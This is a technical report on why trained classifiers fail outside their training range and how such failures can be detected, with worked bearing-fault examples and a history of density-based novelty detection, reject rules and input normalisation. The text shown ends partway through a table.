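# Why trained classifiers fail outside their training range, and how the failure can be detected

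## What it means to leave the training range

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, a paragraph of text or a list of sensor readings, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers use classifiers to filter email, read medical scans and diagnose machines. A training procedure derives the rule for assigning classes from examples that people have labelled. The rule can be very accurate on inputs like those examples and badly wrong on others.

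The training range is the set of operating values and inputs that the training data cover. An operating value is a condition under which an input is recorded, such as a machine's speed, a microphone's gain or a text's length, and is distinct from the class the classifier predicts. Many failures outside the training range begin with a change in an operating value.

### Training, testing and confidence

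Most modern classifiers are neural networks. A network computes a series of intermediate numbers from the input, its features, and its final layer turns these into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts the logits z₁ to z_K of K classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability p_k, and that probability is its confidence. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A confidence of 0.88 therefore measures how much larger one class's logit is than the other's, and does not measure whether the input resembles either class.

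Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each of which raises the probability that the network gives to the correct labels of some training examples. Developers hold back other labelled examples for a test. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual practice, in which developers compare the classifier's outputs with the true labels and put the classifier into production if the results are satisfactory.

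Test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of future accuracy if the test examples and all future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Its standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n) for accuracy a and n test examples, which is about 0.7 percentage points for a score of 95 per cent on 1,000 examples. The calculation is very useful because it doesn't require knowing how the classifier works, but it doesn't show when inputs start coming from a different distribution. The test score then no longer applies, and a larger test set from the original distribution only makes the estimate for that distribution more precise. Researchers call inputs from the training distribution in-distribution and all others out-of-distribution, or OOD.

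### Three boundaries

The simplest way to define the training range is to record the smallest and largest training value of every feature. An input lies outside the range if at least one feature falls beyond its interval. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition for text, where the simplest case is a sequence longer than any in training. The paper also gives a reason to expect errors outside the range. Infinitely many functions match the correct one everywhere inside the intervals but differ from it outside, and the training data give no basis for choosing among them.

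A tighter boundary is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Researchers commonly use "interpolation" for prediction inside the hull and "extrapolation" for prediction outside it.

The support of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. It is a property of the distribution, not the sample, so finite data cannot determine it without further assumptions.

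A recording can lie inside one boundary of the training range and outside another. Suppose a machine's operating condition is described by its speed and load, and all training recordings come from two conditions, 1,200 revolutions per minute (rpm) at 1 horsepower and 1,800 rpm at 3 horsepower. A recording at 1,200 rpm and 3 horsepower lies within the intervals for both speed and load but outside the hull, which is only the line segment between the two conditions. A recording at 1,500 rpm and 2 horsepower lies on that segment, so it is inside the intervals and the hull, but it is outside the support because the training distribution never produces it.

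With many dimensions the disagreement becomes extreme. Take 50,000 training points with 3,072 independent features, the size of a common set of small colour photographs called CIFAR-10. A new draw from the same distribution exceeds the old extremes on any one feature with probability 2/50,001, so it stays within all 3,072 intervals about 88 per cent of the time. Its chance of falling inside the convex hull is practically nil. Both figures describe a point that is in-distribution by construction. (Real pixels are not independent, so the 88 per cent is only an illustration.)

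### The dispute over the convex hull

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) pointed out that data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even without distribution shift, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its boundary. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used this observation to criticize the usual vocabulary of interpolation and extrapolation. They cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the chance that a new point lands in the sample's convex hull goes to zero as d grows unless the sample exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d points. At 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points.

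Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. As they took more pixels into account, the share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially, both for handwritten digits and for two collections of photographs. Using features from a trained network instead of pixels made little difference. With 30 of the network's 512 final features, 14 per cent of the test digits lay inside the hull, and at most 1 per cent of the photographs did. Since networks classify such images well, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that whether an image lies inside the hull does not indicate how well a network will perform on it.

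Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, also found that every test image lay outside the convex hull of the training images, though not far outside. For CIFAR-10, the distance ranged from 1 to 27 per cent of the hull's diameter. That distance still matters, since a network's accuracy dropped from above 90 per cent to 33 per cent when they replaced each test image with the nearest point of the hull.

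In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied by accepting the geometry but disputing the choice of space. He compressed the 128 final features of several small networks with an autoencoder, a second network that encodes data as a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space the vast majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training data. Closeness to individual training examples tracked accuracy better than whether an image lay inside the hull.

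The two camps disagree less than it appears from their titles. Whether a test image counts as interpolation depends on the space in which the hull is drawn, and neither camp found hull membership to be a good predictor of errors. A hull in pixel space is useless as an alarm because practically every image would trigger it, including the great majority that a good network classifies correctly. Intervals and hulls are more useful for speed and load, because in this two-dimensional space they exclude some operating values. But using them requires knowing the operating value, which the classifier's input may not contain.

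### What changes in a shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and classes y factors as P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x). Under covariate shift, only P(x) changes. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on daytime pictures may be used at dusk, when the pictures are darker but what counts as a pedestrian is the same. Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input can have a different correct class. An email that was a harmless invoice notice last year may be the standard text of a fraud this year. An input can also belong to a class that was not in the training data. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a fox as one or the other, because the softmax probabilities of those two classes must sum to one.

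Authors use these terms differently. Ferreira and colleagues sort OOD data into new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, adversarial inputs (small deliberate changes that cause errors) and distributional shifts, which they also call "concept drift". Their examples of concept drift include changes in contrast and brightness, which this report calls covariate shift.

A rule that was correct in training can remain correct under covariate shift if it extends properly to the new inputs. Under concept shift, the old rule is wrong even where training data were plentiful, and this can happen without any visible change in the inputs.

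Many methods try to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by scoring how unusual each input is. Researchers usually evaluate these methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. Suppose three OOD inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four ordinary inputs score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two OOD inputs score higher than all four ordinary ones, and the third scores higher than two. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gives 1.

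### A bearing fault at an unseen speed

Diagnosing machine faults is a small enough example to work through in full. Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center* is a public collection of vibration recordings from a two-horsepower electric motor with pits deliberately made in its bearings. In these bearings, the inner ring, called the inner race, turns with the shaft, the outer race stays still, and balls roll between them. Each time a ball meets a pit, the metal vibrates briefly at a few thousand hertz. The rate of these bursts shows which part is damaged.

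This bearing's geometry determines that rate. Its nine balls circle the shaft more slowly than the shaft turns, completing about 0.3983 of a circuit per shaft turn, so balls pass a pit in the outer race 9 × 0.3983 = 3.585 times per turn. A pit in the inner race moves with the shaft and overtakes the balls, meeting one 9 × (1 − 0.3983) = 5.415 times per turn. NI's *Calculate Characteristic Frequencies and Orders* explains that these multiples are constant for a given bearing as long as the balls do not slip. *CS-SHAP* (2025), a study of how to explain fault classifiers, lists the matching rates for the Case Western bearing at 1,800 rpm, or 30 turns per second, as 107.55 Hz for the outer race and 162.45 Hz for the inner.

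A classifier for these two faults might be trained only at 1,800 rpm, with the dominant repeat rate of the bursts, x, as its single input. The training data form two tight clusters, and a sensible boundary lies halfway between them, at 135 Hz. The outer-race logit is 0, and the inner-race logit is 0.2 × (x − 135). The table gives the classifier's output for both faults at the training speed and at 1,200 rpm, or 20 turns per second.

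| True fault | Speed (rpm) | Repeat rate x (Hz) | Output | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer race | 1,800 | 107.55 | Outer race | 99.6% |
| Inner race | 1,800 | 162.45 | Inner race | 99.6% |
| Outer race | 1,200 | 71.7 | Outer race | above 99.99% |
| Inner race | 1,200 | 108.3 | Outer race (wrong) | 99.5% |

A test at the training speed would show a perfect score. *CS-SHAP* reports 100 per cent accuracy for a much larger network that uses the raw signal, tested on held-out recordings from the same nominal 1,800 rpm. The rows for 1,200 rpm are calculated, because the collection has no recordings near that speed. Case Western Reserve University's *Normal Baseline Data* lists four speeds, from 1,730 to 1,797 rpm. The inner-race rate drops below 135 Hz only under about 1,496 rpm, so testing at every speed in the collection would still miss the error.

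The 0.75 Hz gap between the two confusable faults does little to separate them. *CS-SHAP* cut its recordings into samples of a sixth of a second. A plain spectrum of a sample that short has steps of 6 Hz, which puts both faults at 108 Hz. Slip can also close the gap entirely. *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with a Spectrum Searching Method* (2015) observed rates that seemed to lock onto 3.6 and 5.4 times shaft speed, and with those multiples both faults repeat at exactly 108 Hz.

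At 1,200 rpm, the outer-race fault produces an input far below anything in the training data, which the classifier happens to label correctly. The inner-race fault produces an ordinary-looking input at this unfamiliar speed, and the classifier gets it wrong. A detector that examines only x will therefore flag the input that was labelled correctly. Suppose it scores each input by the distance to the nearest training frequency, on the 6 Hz scale, and the two faults are equally common. Outer-race faults at 1,200 rpm score higher than every input from 1,800 rpm, while inner-race faults tie with those inputs, so the detector's AUROC for recognising the new speed is 0.75. Its AUROC for finding the classifier's errors among the 1,200 rpm inputs is 0, because every error scores lower than every correct answer.

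No law of mechanics changed between the two speeds. Write s for shaft speed. The probability of each fault given both numbers, P(y | x, s), is the same throughout: bursts at 108 Hz mean an outer-race fault at 30 turns per second and an inner-race fault at 20. For someone who records the pair (x, s), the move to 1,200 rpm is a covariate shift. The classifier receives x alone, and for x alone the relevant probability is an average over speeds:

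P(y | x) = Σ_s P(y | x, s) P(s | x)

All the training data come from a speed of 30 turns per second, where the probability of an outer-race fault given a frequency of 108 Hz is 1. In use, the speed is 20 turns per second and that probability is 0. The change in speed would be a covariate shift if speed were an input to the classifier. Because speed is left out, the change alters the probability of a fault given the inputs, which makes it a concept shift.

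Retraining on recordings from both speeds would not fix this. If the two speeds and the two faults are equally common, half of all inputs are at 108 Hz, evenly split between the classes, so no rule that uses x alone can exceed 75 per cent accuracy. The classifier also needs the shaft speed. Adding it as a second input would show that 1,200 rpm is outside the range of a classifier trained at 1,800 rpm. Dividing the repeat rate by the shaft speed would remove the effect of speed altogether, because the ratio is 3.585 for one fault and 5.415 for the other at any speed.

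## The first dispute over neural classifiers and extrapolation, 1990 to 1994

Chemical engineers ran into failures of this kind around 1990, when they began to train neural networks to diagnose faults in process plants. Kramer and Leonard's *Diagnosis Using Backpropagation Neural Networks* (1990) showed that the networks classified regions without training data arbitrarily and had no way to detect when they lacked data. Kramer and Leonard attributed the problem to small training sets for faults, fault classes that can shift away from their training examples, and sensors that go missing or develop a bias. A biased sensor adds the same error to every reading, which is enough to move a familiar condition outside the training range.

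### Planes and distances

These networks used sigmoid units. Each unit computes a weighted sum u of its inputs, then outputs 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which rises from 0 to 1 as the input crosses a plane. Beyond the plane, the output approaches 1 and stays there however far away the input is. Kramer (1992), in *Fault Detection & Diagnosis Using Neural Network Approaches*, showed the consequence in an example with one normal class and two faults, two sensor readings, and 30 training examples per class. The planes divided the whole space, so the network assigned every point to some class, and they tended to run close to the edge of one class instead of midway between two.

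Kramer's partial check for missing training data was to add up the network's outputs. The network had one output per class, trained towards 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With enough examples, such outputs approximate the class probabilities, which sum to 1. A sum far from 1 therefore indicates a region where training was insufficient, but a sum near 1 does not show that training was sufficient. The check does not work on most modern classifiers, because their softmax outputs always sum to 1.

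Kramer and Leonard preferred classifiers based on distance. In a radial basis function network, each unit has a centre m among the training data and a width σ, and its output for an input x is

a(x) = exp(−‖x − m‖² / σ²)

At the centre the output is 1, at one width it is 0.37, and at three widths it is about 0.0001. In Kramer's example these networks placed the boundaries between classes well. Their class outputs, however, summed to about one everywhere, so the check on the sum flagged nothing. To recognise a novel input, Kramer looked at the units themselves and raised an alarm if the largest a(x) fell below a cutoff such as 0.5, which corresponds to a distance of 0.83 widths from the nearest centre. (A later section covers the proof that such networks lose confidence far from their data.)

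Barnard and Wessels replied in *Extrapolation and Interpolation in Neural Network Classifiers* (1992), arguing that the fault lay in using an interpolating technique for a task that required extrapolation. Their argument has considerable merit, because in any type of classifier the training data fix the boundary only where examples of different classes meet. Sarle, who maintained a widely read list of questions and answers about neural networks, wrote that good generalisation requires the training cases to be a large and representative sample. He counted a case as interpolation only if it was more or less surrounded by nearby training cases. Where the sample was large and representative, sigmoid networks had no special weakness. In *Practical Characteristics of Neural Network and Conventional Pattern Classifiers* (1989), Lee and Lippmann had compared eight neural and conventional classifiers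 on two speech tasks and two artificial ones, and found statistically equivalent error rates on almost all of the tasks.

The critics of sigmoid networks had to accept that a distance rule also withholds some correct answers, because a plane sometimes extends in the right direction beyond the training data. In the bearing example of the previous section, a distance cutoff would have withheld the correct answer for the outer-race fault at 1,200 rpm.

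The dispute depends on whether anyone can collect representative data. An engineer working on speech can record more speakers, but a plant or a large antenna has thousands of possible faults, most of which have never happened, and the operator doesn't know which incoming readings require the classifier to extrapolate. Barnard and Wessels were right that changing the classifier can't supply the missing labels. But Kramer and Leonard wanted a warning that the classifier was extrapolating, which requires only the positions of the training inputs, and those are available.

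### Rejecting inputs with low confidence

Pattern recognition already had a method for withholding doubtful answers. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for deciding when a classifier should abstain. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) restates it, the classifier abstains when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the loss from rejecting the input. Suppose a wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 100 and a referral to a human carries a loss of 10. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 100(1 − p), so the classifier should answer if p is at least 0.9 and refer the input otherwise.

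Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the reject rates alone, without labelling any inputs. If lowering the threshold from 0.92 to 0.90 admits another 4 per cent of inputs, the classifier will misclassify about 9 per cent of those, and the overall error rate will rise by about 0.36 percentage points.

Both results assume that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can compensate for a class whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low, but they cannot help with an input whose probability has no basis in data.

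The bearing classifier's confidence is 0.5 at a repeat rate of 135 Hz, halfway between the two training clusters, so Chow's rule rejects inputs near there. At 400 Hz, far above anything in training, the logit is 0.2 × (400 − 135) = 53 and the confidence is indistinguishable from 1, so the rule accepts the input at any threshold. Low confidence marks inputs that lie between known classes, so the rule can miss an input that is far from all of them but not between any two.

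### Modelling the density of the inputs

In September 1993, at a conference in Amsterdam, Christopher Bishop presented a remedy that left the classifier unchanged and added a second model. The second model estimates p(x), the probability density of the training inputs. Where p(x) is low, the system treats the input as novel and the network's output as unreliable. The journal version, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994), investigated how the reliability of a network's outputs depends on the novelty of its inputs.

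The reason lies in what training minimises. Over many examples, the training error approaches an average of the loss at each point x, weighted by p(x):

training error ≈ ∫ loss(x) p(x) dx

A network can be badly wrong where the density of the training data, p(x), is close to zero, because errors there add almost nothing to the training loss. The density therefore measures how strongly training constrained the network's output at x.

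Bishop demonstrated the procedure on oil pipelines that also carry water and gas. The task, described in *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995), was to monitor the flow of oil without intruding into the pipe. Engineers often cannot model such systems from first principles, so they train networks on labelled examples and have no theory against which to check an odd output. Independently, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a sum of Gaussian densities to normal medical recordings and used it to detect epileptic seizures.

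Bishop also conjectured that a network's own uncertainty varies inversely with the input density, which would have reduced the need for the separate model. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues (1995) analysed this conjecture for regression, where the output is a number, in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*. Their simplest model divides the input space into bins and estimates one value per bin. If a bin contains n training points and the noise variance is σ², the variance due to limited data is σ²/n. Since n is roughly the total number of points times the density times the bin's volume, this variance is inversely proportional to the density. Experiments with smoother models and a small network gave similar results.

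But the relation holds only where data are plentiful, and there the noise in the data is much larger than this part of the uncertainty. Williams and colleagues also found that a single isolated training point reduces the variance nearby to less than twice the assumed noise level. A model that assumes the same noise everywhere will therefore make very confident predictions there on the basis of one example.

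### Smyth's unknown class

A density by itself does not determine how low is too low. Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (1993), gave an answer through Bayes' rule while building a fault monitor for the antennas with which NASA's Deep Space Network tracks spacecraft. Smyth added an "unknown" class to the known ones. Its probability given the features x is

P(unknown | x) = p(x | unknown) P(unknown) / [p(x | unknown) P(unknown) + p(x | known) P(known)]

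The density model supplies p(x | known), and the designer has to choose the other quantities. The ordinary classifier still divides the remaining probability among the known classes, so its output for each class is multiplied by 1 − P(unknown | x).

Take a prior probability of 0.01 for the unknown class and a density of 0.01 for its features. If an input has a density of 0.05 under the known classes, then

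P(unknown | x) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.002

Now take an input whose density under the known classes is only 0.000001:

P(unknown | x) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.000001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.990

Suppose the network gives a tachometer fault a probability of 0.999 for both inputs. Multiplication lowers this to 0.997 for the first input and to about 0.01 for the second.

Smyth tried the method on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California. Every four seconds the system computed 12 features from the sensor signals. A network with eight hidden units distinguished normal operation from three common faults. The density model was a sum of ten Gaussians over the two features most sensitive to change. A hidden Markov model, which accounts for the antenna's tendency to stay in its current state, combined the results over time. Smyth assumed that unknown disturbances last ten seconds on average, or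 2.5 four-second windows, which implies a 0.6 probability of staying in that state from one window to the next.

During a run of about an hour, Smyth introduced two known faults for 15 minutes each. Between the eighth and tenth minutes, before the first fault, the system reported an unknown state. Smyth inspected the raw signals behind this apparent false alarm and found large transients of unknown origin. The network without a density model also stopped reporting the normal state at that point, but it classified the disturbance as one of the known faults. A density model without the network detected unknown states about as well as the combination but was significantly worse at telling known faults apart. When Smyth left known faults out of training and then presented them, the combined system classified them as unknown in every case. These trials were few and used one kind of machine, but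 they were an appropriate test because the faults were new to the classifier.

The designer's choice of p(x | unknown) is the weak point, as Smyth acknowledged. Smyth assumed a flat density over a bounded range of feature values. The density of 0.01 in the calculation above could come from two features that each range over 10 units. If the designer widens each range to 100 units, the density falls to 0.0001 and the probability that the second input is unknown falls from 99 to 50 per cent, even though the input and the training data are the same. At 1,000 units, the probability is 1 per cent. The alternative is to set a threshold on the known density directly, which Smyth considered no easier.

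Density models also miss any unfamiliar condition that produces familiar inputs. For example, they miss the inner-race fault at 1,200 rpm if they leave out shaft speed.

### Foreign images with higher likelihood

Smyth used only two of the 12 features because density estimates get worse quickly as features are added. By 2018 deep generative models could estimate densities over thousands of pixels, and many researchers expected them to make the 1994 remedy work for images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) and found that the remedy could fail even with these models.

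Their main subject was Glow, a normalising flow (the name has nothing to do with input normalisation). A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size, and training makes these vectors resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of an image is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

where the last term accounts for how much f stretches or compresses space around x. Nalisnick and colleagues reported the negative logarithm in bits per dimension, so lower values mean higher likelihood.

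| Training images | Held-out images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits per image. A rule that rejects low-density inputs would accept the house numbers and reject the animals first. A later test of Glow on these two datasets gave an AUROC of 0.064, far worse than chance.

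Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term, because it accounted for the high likelihood of the house numbers. They retrained Glow with that term held constant across images, but the reversal remained. It also appeared in two other families of generative model, and averaging five flows did not remove it. A flow trained on house numbers did not show the reversal, however, and gave CIFAR-10 images the lower likelihood.

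Their explanation was that the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, with roughly the same average pixel values and a smaller variance. For the constant-stretch flow, they derived an approximation that predicts higher likelihood for such images whatever the network's weights. It also predicts that greying an image raises its likelihood, because greying brings the pixels closer to the middle value, and this held when they tested it.

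A Gaussian example shows why dimension matters so much. Suppose the training data have 3,072 independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the foreign data differ only in having standard deviation 0.5. The log density of a point under the training distribution is a constant minus half its squared distance from the centre. That squared distance averages 3,072 for ordinary points and 768 for foreign ones, so the log density of foreign points is higher by 1,152 on average. With only two features, the difference would be 0.75. Yet the two groups are easy to tell apart with 3,072 features, because the squared distance of ordinary points has a standard deviation of only about 78, so they almost never lie as close to the centre as foreign points do. Although the density is highest at the centre, almost all ordinary points lie in a shell far from it, which statisticians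 call the typical set.

### Competing explanations and repairs

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem put the reversal in general terms in 2022. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on their formula. Let P be the training distribution, Q the foreign one and M the model. The average log likelihood of ordinary inputs minus that of foreign inputs equals

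KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is a divergence that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For a perfect model, M = P, so the second term is zero. The difference is still negative if H(P) exceeds H(Q) by more than KL(Q‖P). Varied photographs have much higher entropy than plain house numbers, so better training may not remove the reversal.

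*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) recounts that Zhang and colleagues rejected the typical-set explanation in 2021 and blamed errors in the estimated density instead. If the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs gives zero density to house numbers, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, and a perfect model could not assign house numbers the higher likelihood. The reversal would then have to come from estimation error. If the true density is merely small, entropy alone can explain the reversal. A finite sample cannot settle which case holds, because it does not determine the distribution's support.

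Most of the proposed fixes adjust the likelihood for how simple the image is. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists likelihood ratios, which compare the model with a second one that captures background statistics, and corrections for input complexity, which can use the size of the compressed image file. Typicality tests flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, and would separate the two Gaussians above without error. All these methods reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers. The 2026 paper instead keeps the response of every node in its model and tests inputs in batches, while *The Signal in the Noise* applies goodness-of-fit tests to the model's internal variables.

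Kim and Yoon's own fix adds random noise to each image before the flow evaluates it, with more noise for images that are less similar to stored training examples. A separate pretrained network measures the similarity. Noise raises entropy, which lowers the likelihood of dissimilar images, and this put the likelihoods in the right order on ten pairs of image collections. When Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the images, it performed comparably. The flow was evidently measuring how much noise it received, and the information about novelty came from the similarity measure. The method is therefore close to the distance rule that Kramer and Leonard had favoured, now applied to features from a deep network, which a later section discusses.

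The density method has held up much better on tables of measurements. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, applied a simple flow with a plain likelihood threshold to 47 tabular datasets. Its mean AUROC was 0.858, higher than that of the 13 other detectors they compared. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, where most of the other detectors also scored below 0.5. The researchers chose each detector's settings by its average score on these same datasets, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic, though every detector had that advantage.

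Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast with images to dimension and to correlation between features. Most of their datasets have fewer than 100 features, and these are less correlated than neighbouring pixels. To test the effect of dimension, they compressed images to fewer components. With a flow trained on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.08 at 1,024 components to 0.35 at 30. That is still worse than chance, so low dimension alone does not make the method work when the foreign data vary much less than the training data. This happens when a machine falls silent or a sensor sticks near its average reading.

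## Normalising inputs and layers, from 1998

Developers usually rescale sensor readings before passing them to a classifier, and the choice of scale affects the input that results from an operating value not seen in training. Depending on the scheme, a machine that runs far too fast can produce an extreme input, a mildly unusual one, or one identical to an input from training.

Rescaling was originally meant to speed up training. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) collected practical tricks for training neural networks and explained why they work. Course notes on co-author Genevieve Orr's site at Willamette University give a worked example. A small network predicts a number from a car's weight in pounds, which averages about 3,000. The best connection weight is about 0.01 in size, so a 10 per cent error in it (0.001) changes the output by 3,000 × 0.001 = 3. Each training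 step changes the connection weight by the learning rate times the output error times the input, which is 9,000 times the learning rate. The learning rate therefore has to be below about one ten-millionth to avoid overshooting. The network also adds a constant, called the bias, to its output. At that learning rate, the bias takes 10 million steps to move by 0.1.

Subtracting the mean from the input and dividing by the standard deviation gives it a typical size of 1. A learning rate of 0.1 then suits both the connection weight and the bias, and reduces an error in either one a hundredfold in about 44 steps. The mean and standard deviation can be rough estimates. For the car data, the notes use 3,000 and 1,000, both guessed from a plot. Rough values work because the network's weights adapt during training to whatever constants the developer picks. After training, changing these constants without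 adjusting the weights to match changes the output.

### Constants from the training set

*Extended Deep Adaptive Input Normalization for Preprocessing Time Series Data* (September et al., 2023) describes the usual ways to normalise inputs, using constants computed in one pass through the training data. Z-scoring subtracts the training mean and divides by the training standard deviation. Min-max scaling maps the smallest training value to 0 and the largest to 1. Clipping, or winsorisation, replaces any value beyond a cutoff with the cutoff.

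Suppose a machine's speeds in the training data run from 1,000 to 2,000 rpm, with a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 250. The table shows how each scheme transforms speeds inside and outside that range.

| Speed (rpm) | Z-score | Min-max | Min-max, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,500 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2,600 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

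The z-score is always four times the min-max value minus two, so a network's first layer can convert one into the other by adjusting its weights. Both schemes preserve the speed exactly, so a min-max value of 1.6 and a z-score of 4.4 represent the same speed, equally far outside the training range. Neither scheme protects the classifier from such a speed.

Clipping loses information. At 2,600 rpm the classifier receives the same input as at 2,000 rpm and gives the same output with the same confidence. This is useful if the reading is a glitch, because a single wildly wrong value can't push the logits to extremes. But if the machine really is running at 2,600 rpm, no later stage of the system can detect this from the clipped value.

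September and colleagues use a smoother version, which replaces x with β tanh((x − μ)/β) + μ, where μ is the mean and β sets the width. With β = 1, the z-scores above become 0.964 at 2,000 rpm, 0.9997 at 2,600 and almost 1 at 5,000. The outputs for 2,600 and 5,000 rpm still differ, but by less than a hundredth of the difference between those for 1,900 and 2,000. Their network learns in what proportion to mix the squashed value with the original, so part of the difference can survive.

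A developer can also hide a shift by recomputing the constants on new data. If the machine now runs between 2,100 and 3,100 rpm, with a mean of 2,600 and the same standard deviation, the new constants map 2,600 rpm to 0, which represented 1,500 rpm in training.

### Constants from each input

Per-sample scaling recomputes the constants for every recording. The recording (1, 2, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.816, so z-scoring turns it into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The recording (10, 20, 30) has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8.16, so it becomes the same vector. If a recording x changes to ax + b, with a positive gain a and any offset b, its mean is multiplied by a and then shifted by b, and its standard deviation is multiplied by a, so z-scoring cancels both a and b.

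Normalising each series to remove its gain and offset is an advantage when these are nuisances. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, defend the practice with GunPoint, a set of time series tracking the hands of actors who either draw a gun or only point. The absolute height of the hand would help a classifier a little on the original recordings. In a second session, the camera might be zoomed differently, the actors might stand closer to it, or one of them might wear high heels. Any of these changes would badly mislead a classifier that relied on raw height but would not affect one trained on normalised series.

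Dau and colleagues acknowledge that scaling is sometimes a bad idea, though they believe such cases are very rare. It was hard to check how rare using their archive, because its series were already scaled and at least a thousand papers had used them in that form. For the data sets they added in 2018, they supplied raw values where possible.

Sometimes the class depends on the signal's level. If a worn bearing vibrates with the same pattern as an undamaged one but ten times as strongly, per-sample scaling makes the two identical, and no classifier can then separate them. Scaling can also reverse the order of two values. Suppose one customer's credit score rises from 600 to 610 to 620, and another's falls from 700 to 690 to 680. After scaling, the first customer's latest score is 1.22 and the second's is −1.22, although 680 is the better score. September and colleagues built a version of their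 method that preserves order for data of this kind.

Near-silent recordings cause a different problem. When a machine stops, its vibration sensor still records a little electrical noise, and dividing by the recording's tiny standard deviation enlarges that noise to the size of a normal signal. A constant recording has a standard deviation of zero, so the division fails.

### Range checks on raw values

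A range check has to run before any of this scaling. After per-sample z-scoring, every recording has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a monitor that tracks those two quantities would not flag a signal a thousand times too strong. Clipping forces every value into the training interval, so a range check placed after it can never raise an alarm.

The check needs only the training range of each raw feature. With per-sample scaling, the system already computes each recording's mean and standard deviation, so it can compare these with their training ranges instead of discarding them. If the training recordings had standard deviations between 0.5 and 2, the recording (10, 20, 30), whose standard deviation is 8.16, triggers an alarm.

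False alarms become more likely as the number of features grows. With 1,000 training recordings and 100 independent features, an ordinary new recording has about an 18 per cent chance of falling outside the training range on at least one feature, so the limits usually need a margin. The check will also flag the actor's high heels, because it responds to any departure from the training range, even a harmless one.

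### Dividing by a measured cause

The bearing classifier described earlier confused an inner-race fault at 1,200 rpm with an outer-race fault at 1,800 rpm, because both repeat about 108 times per second. Per-sample scaling can't help a classifier whose input is a single number, since subtracting the mean leaves zero. Dividing the repeat rate by the shaft speed in turns per second does help:

| True fault | Speed (rpm) | Repeat rate (Hz) | Repeats per turn | Output | Confidence |
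|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer race | 1,800 | 107.55 | 3.585 | Outer race | 99.6% |
| Inner race | 1,800 | 162.45 | 5.415 | Inner race | 99.6% |
| Outer race | 1,200 | 71.7 | 3.585 | Outer race | 99.6% |
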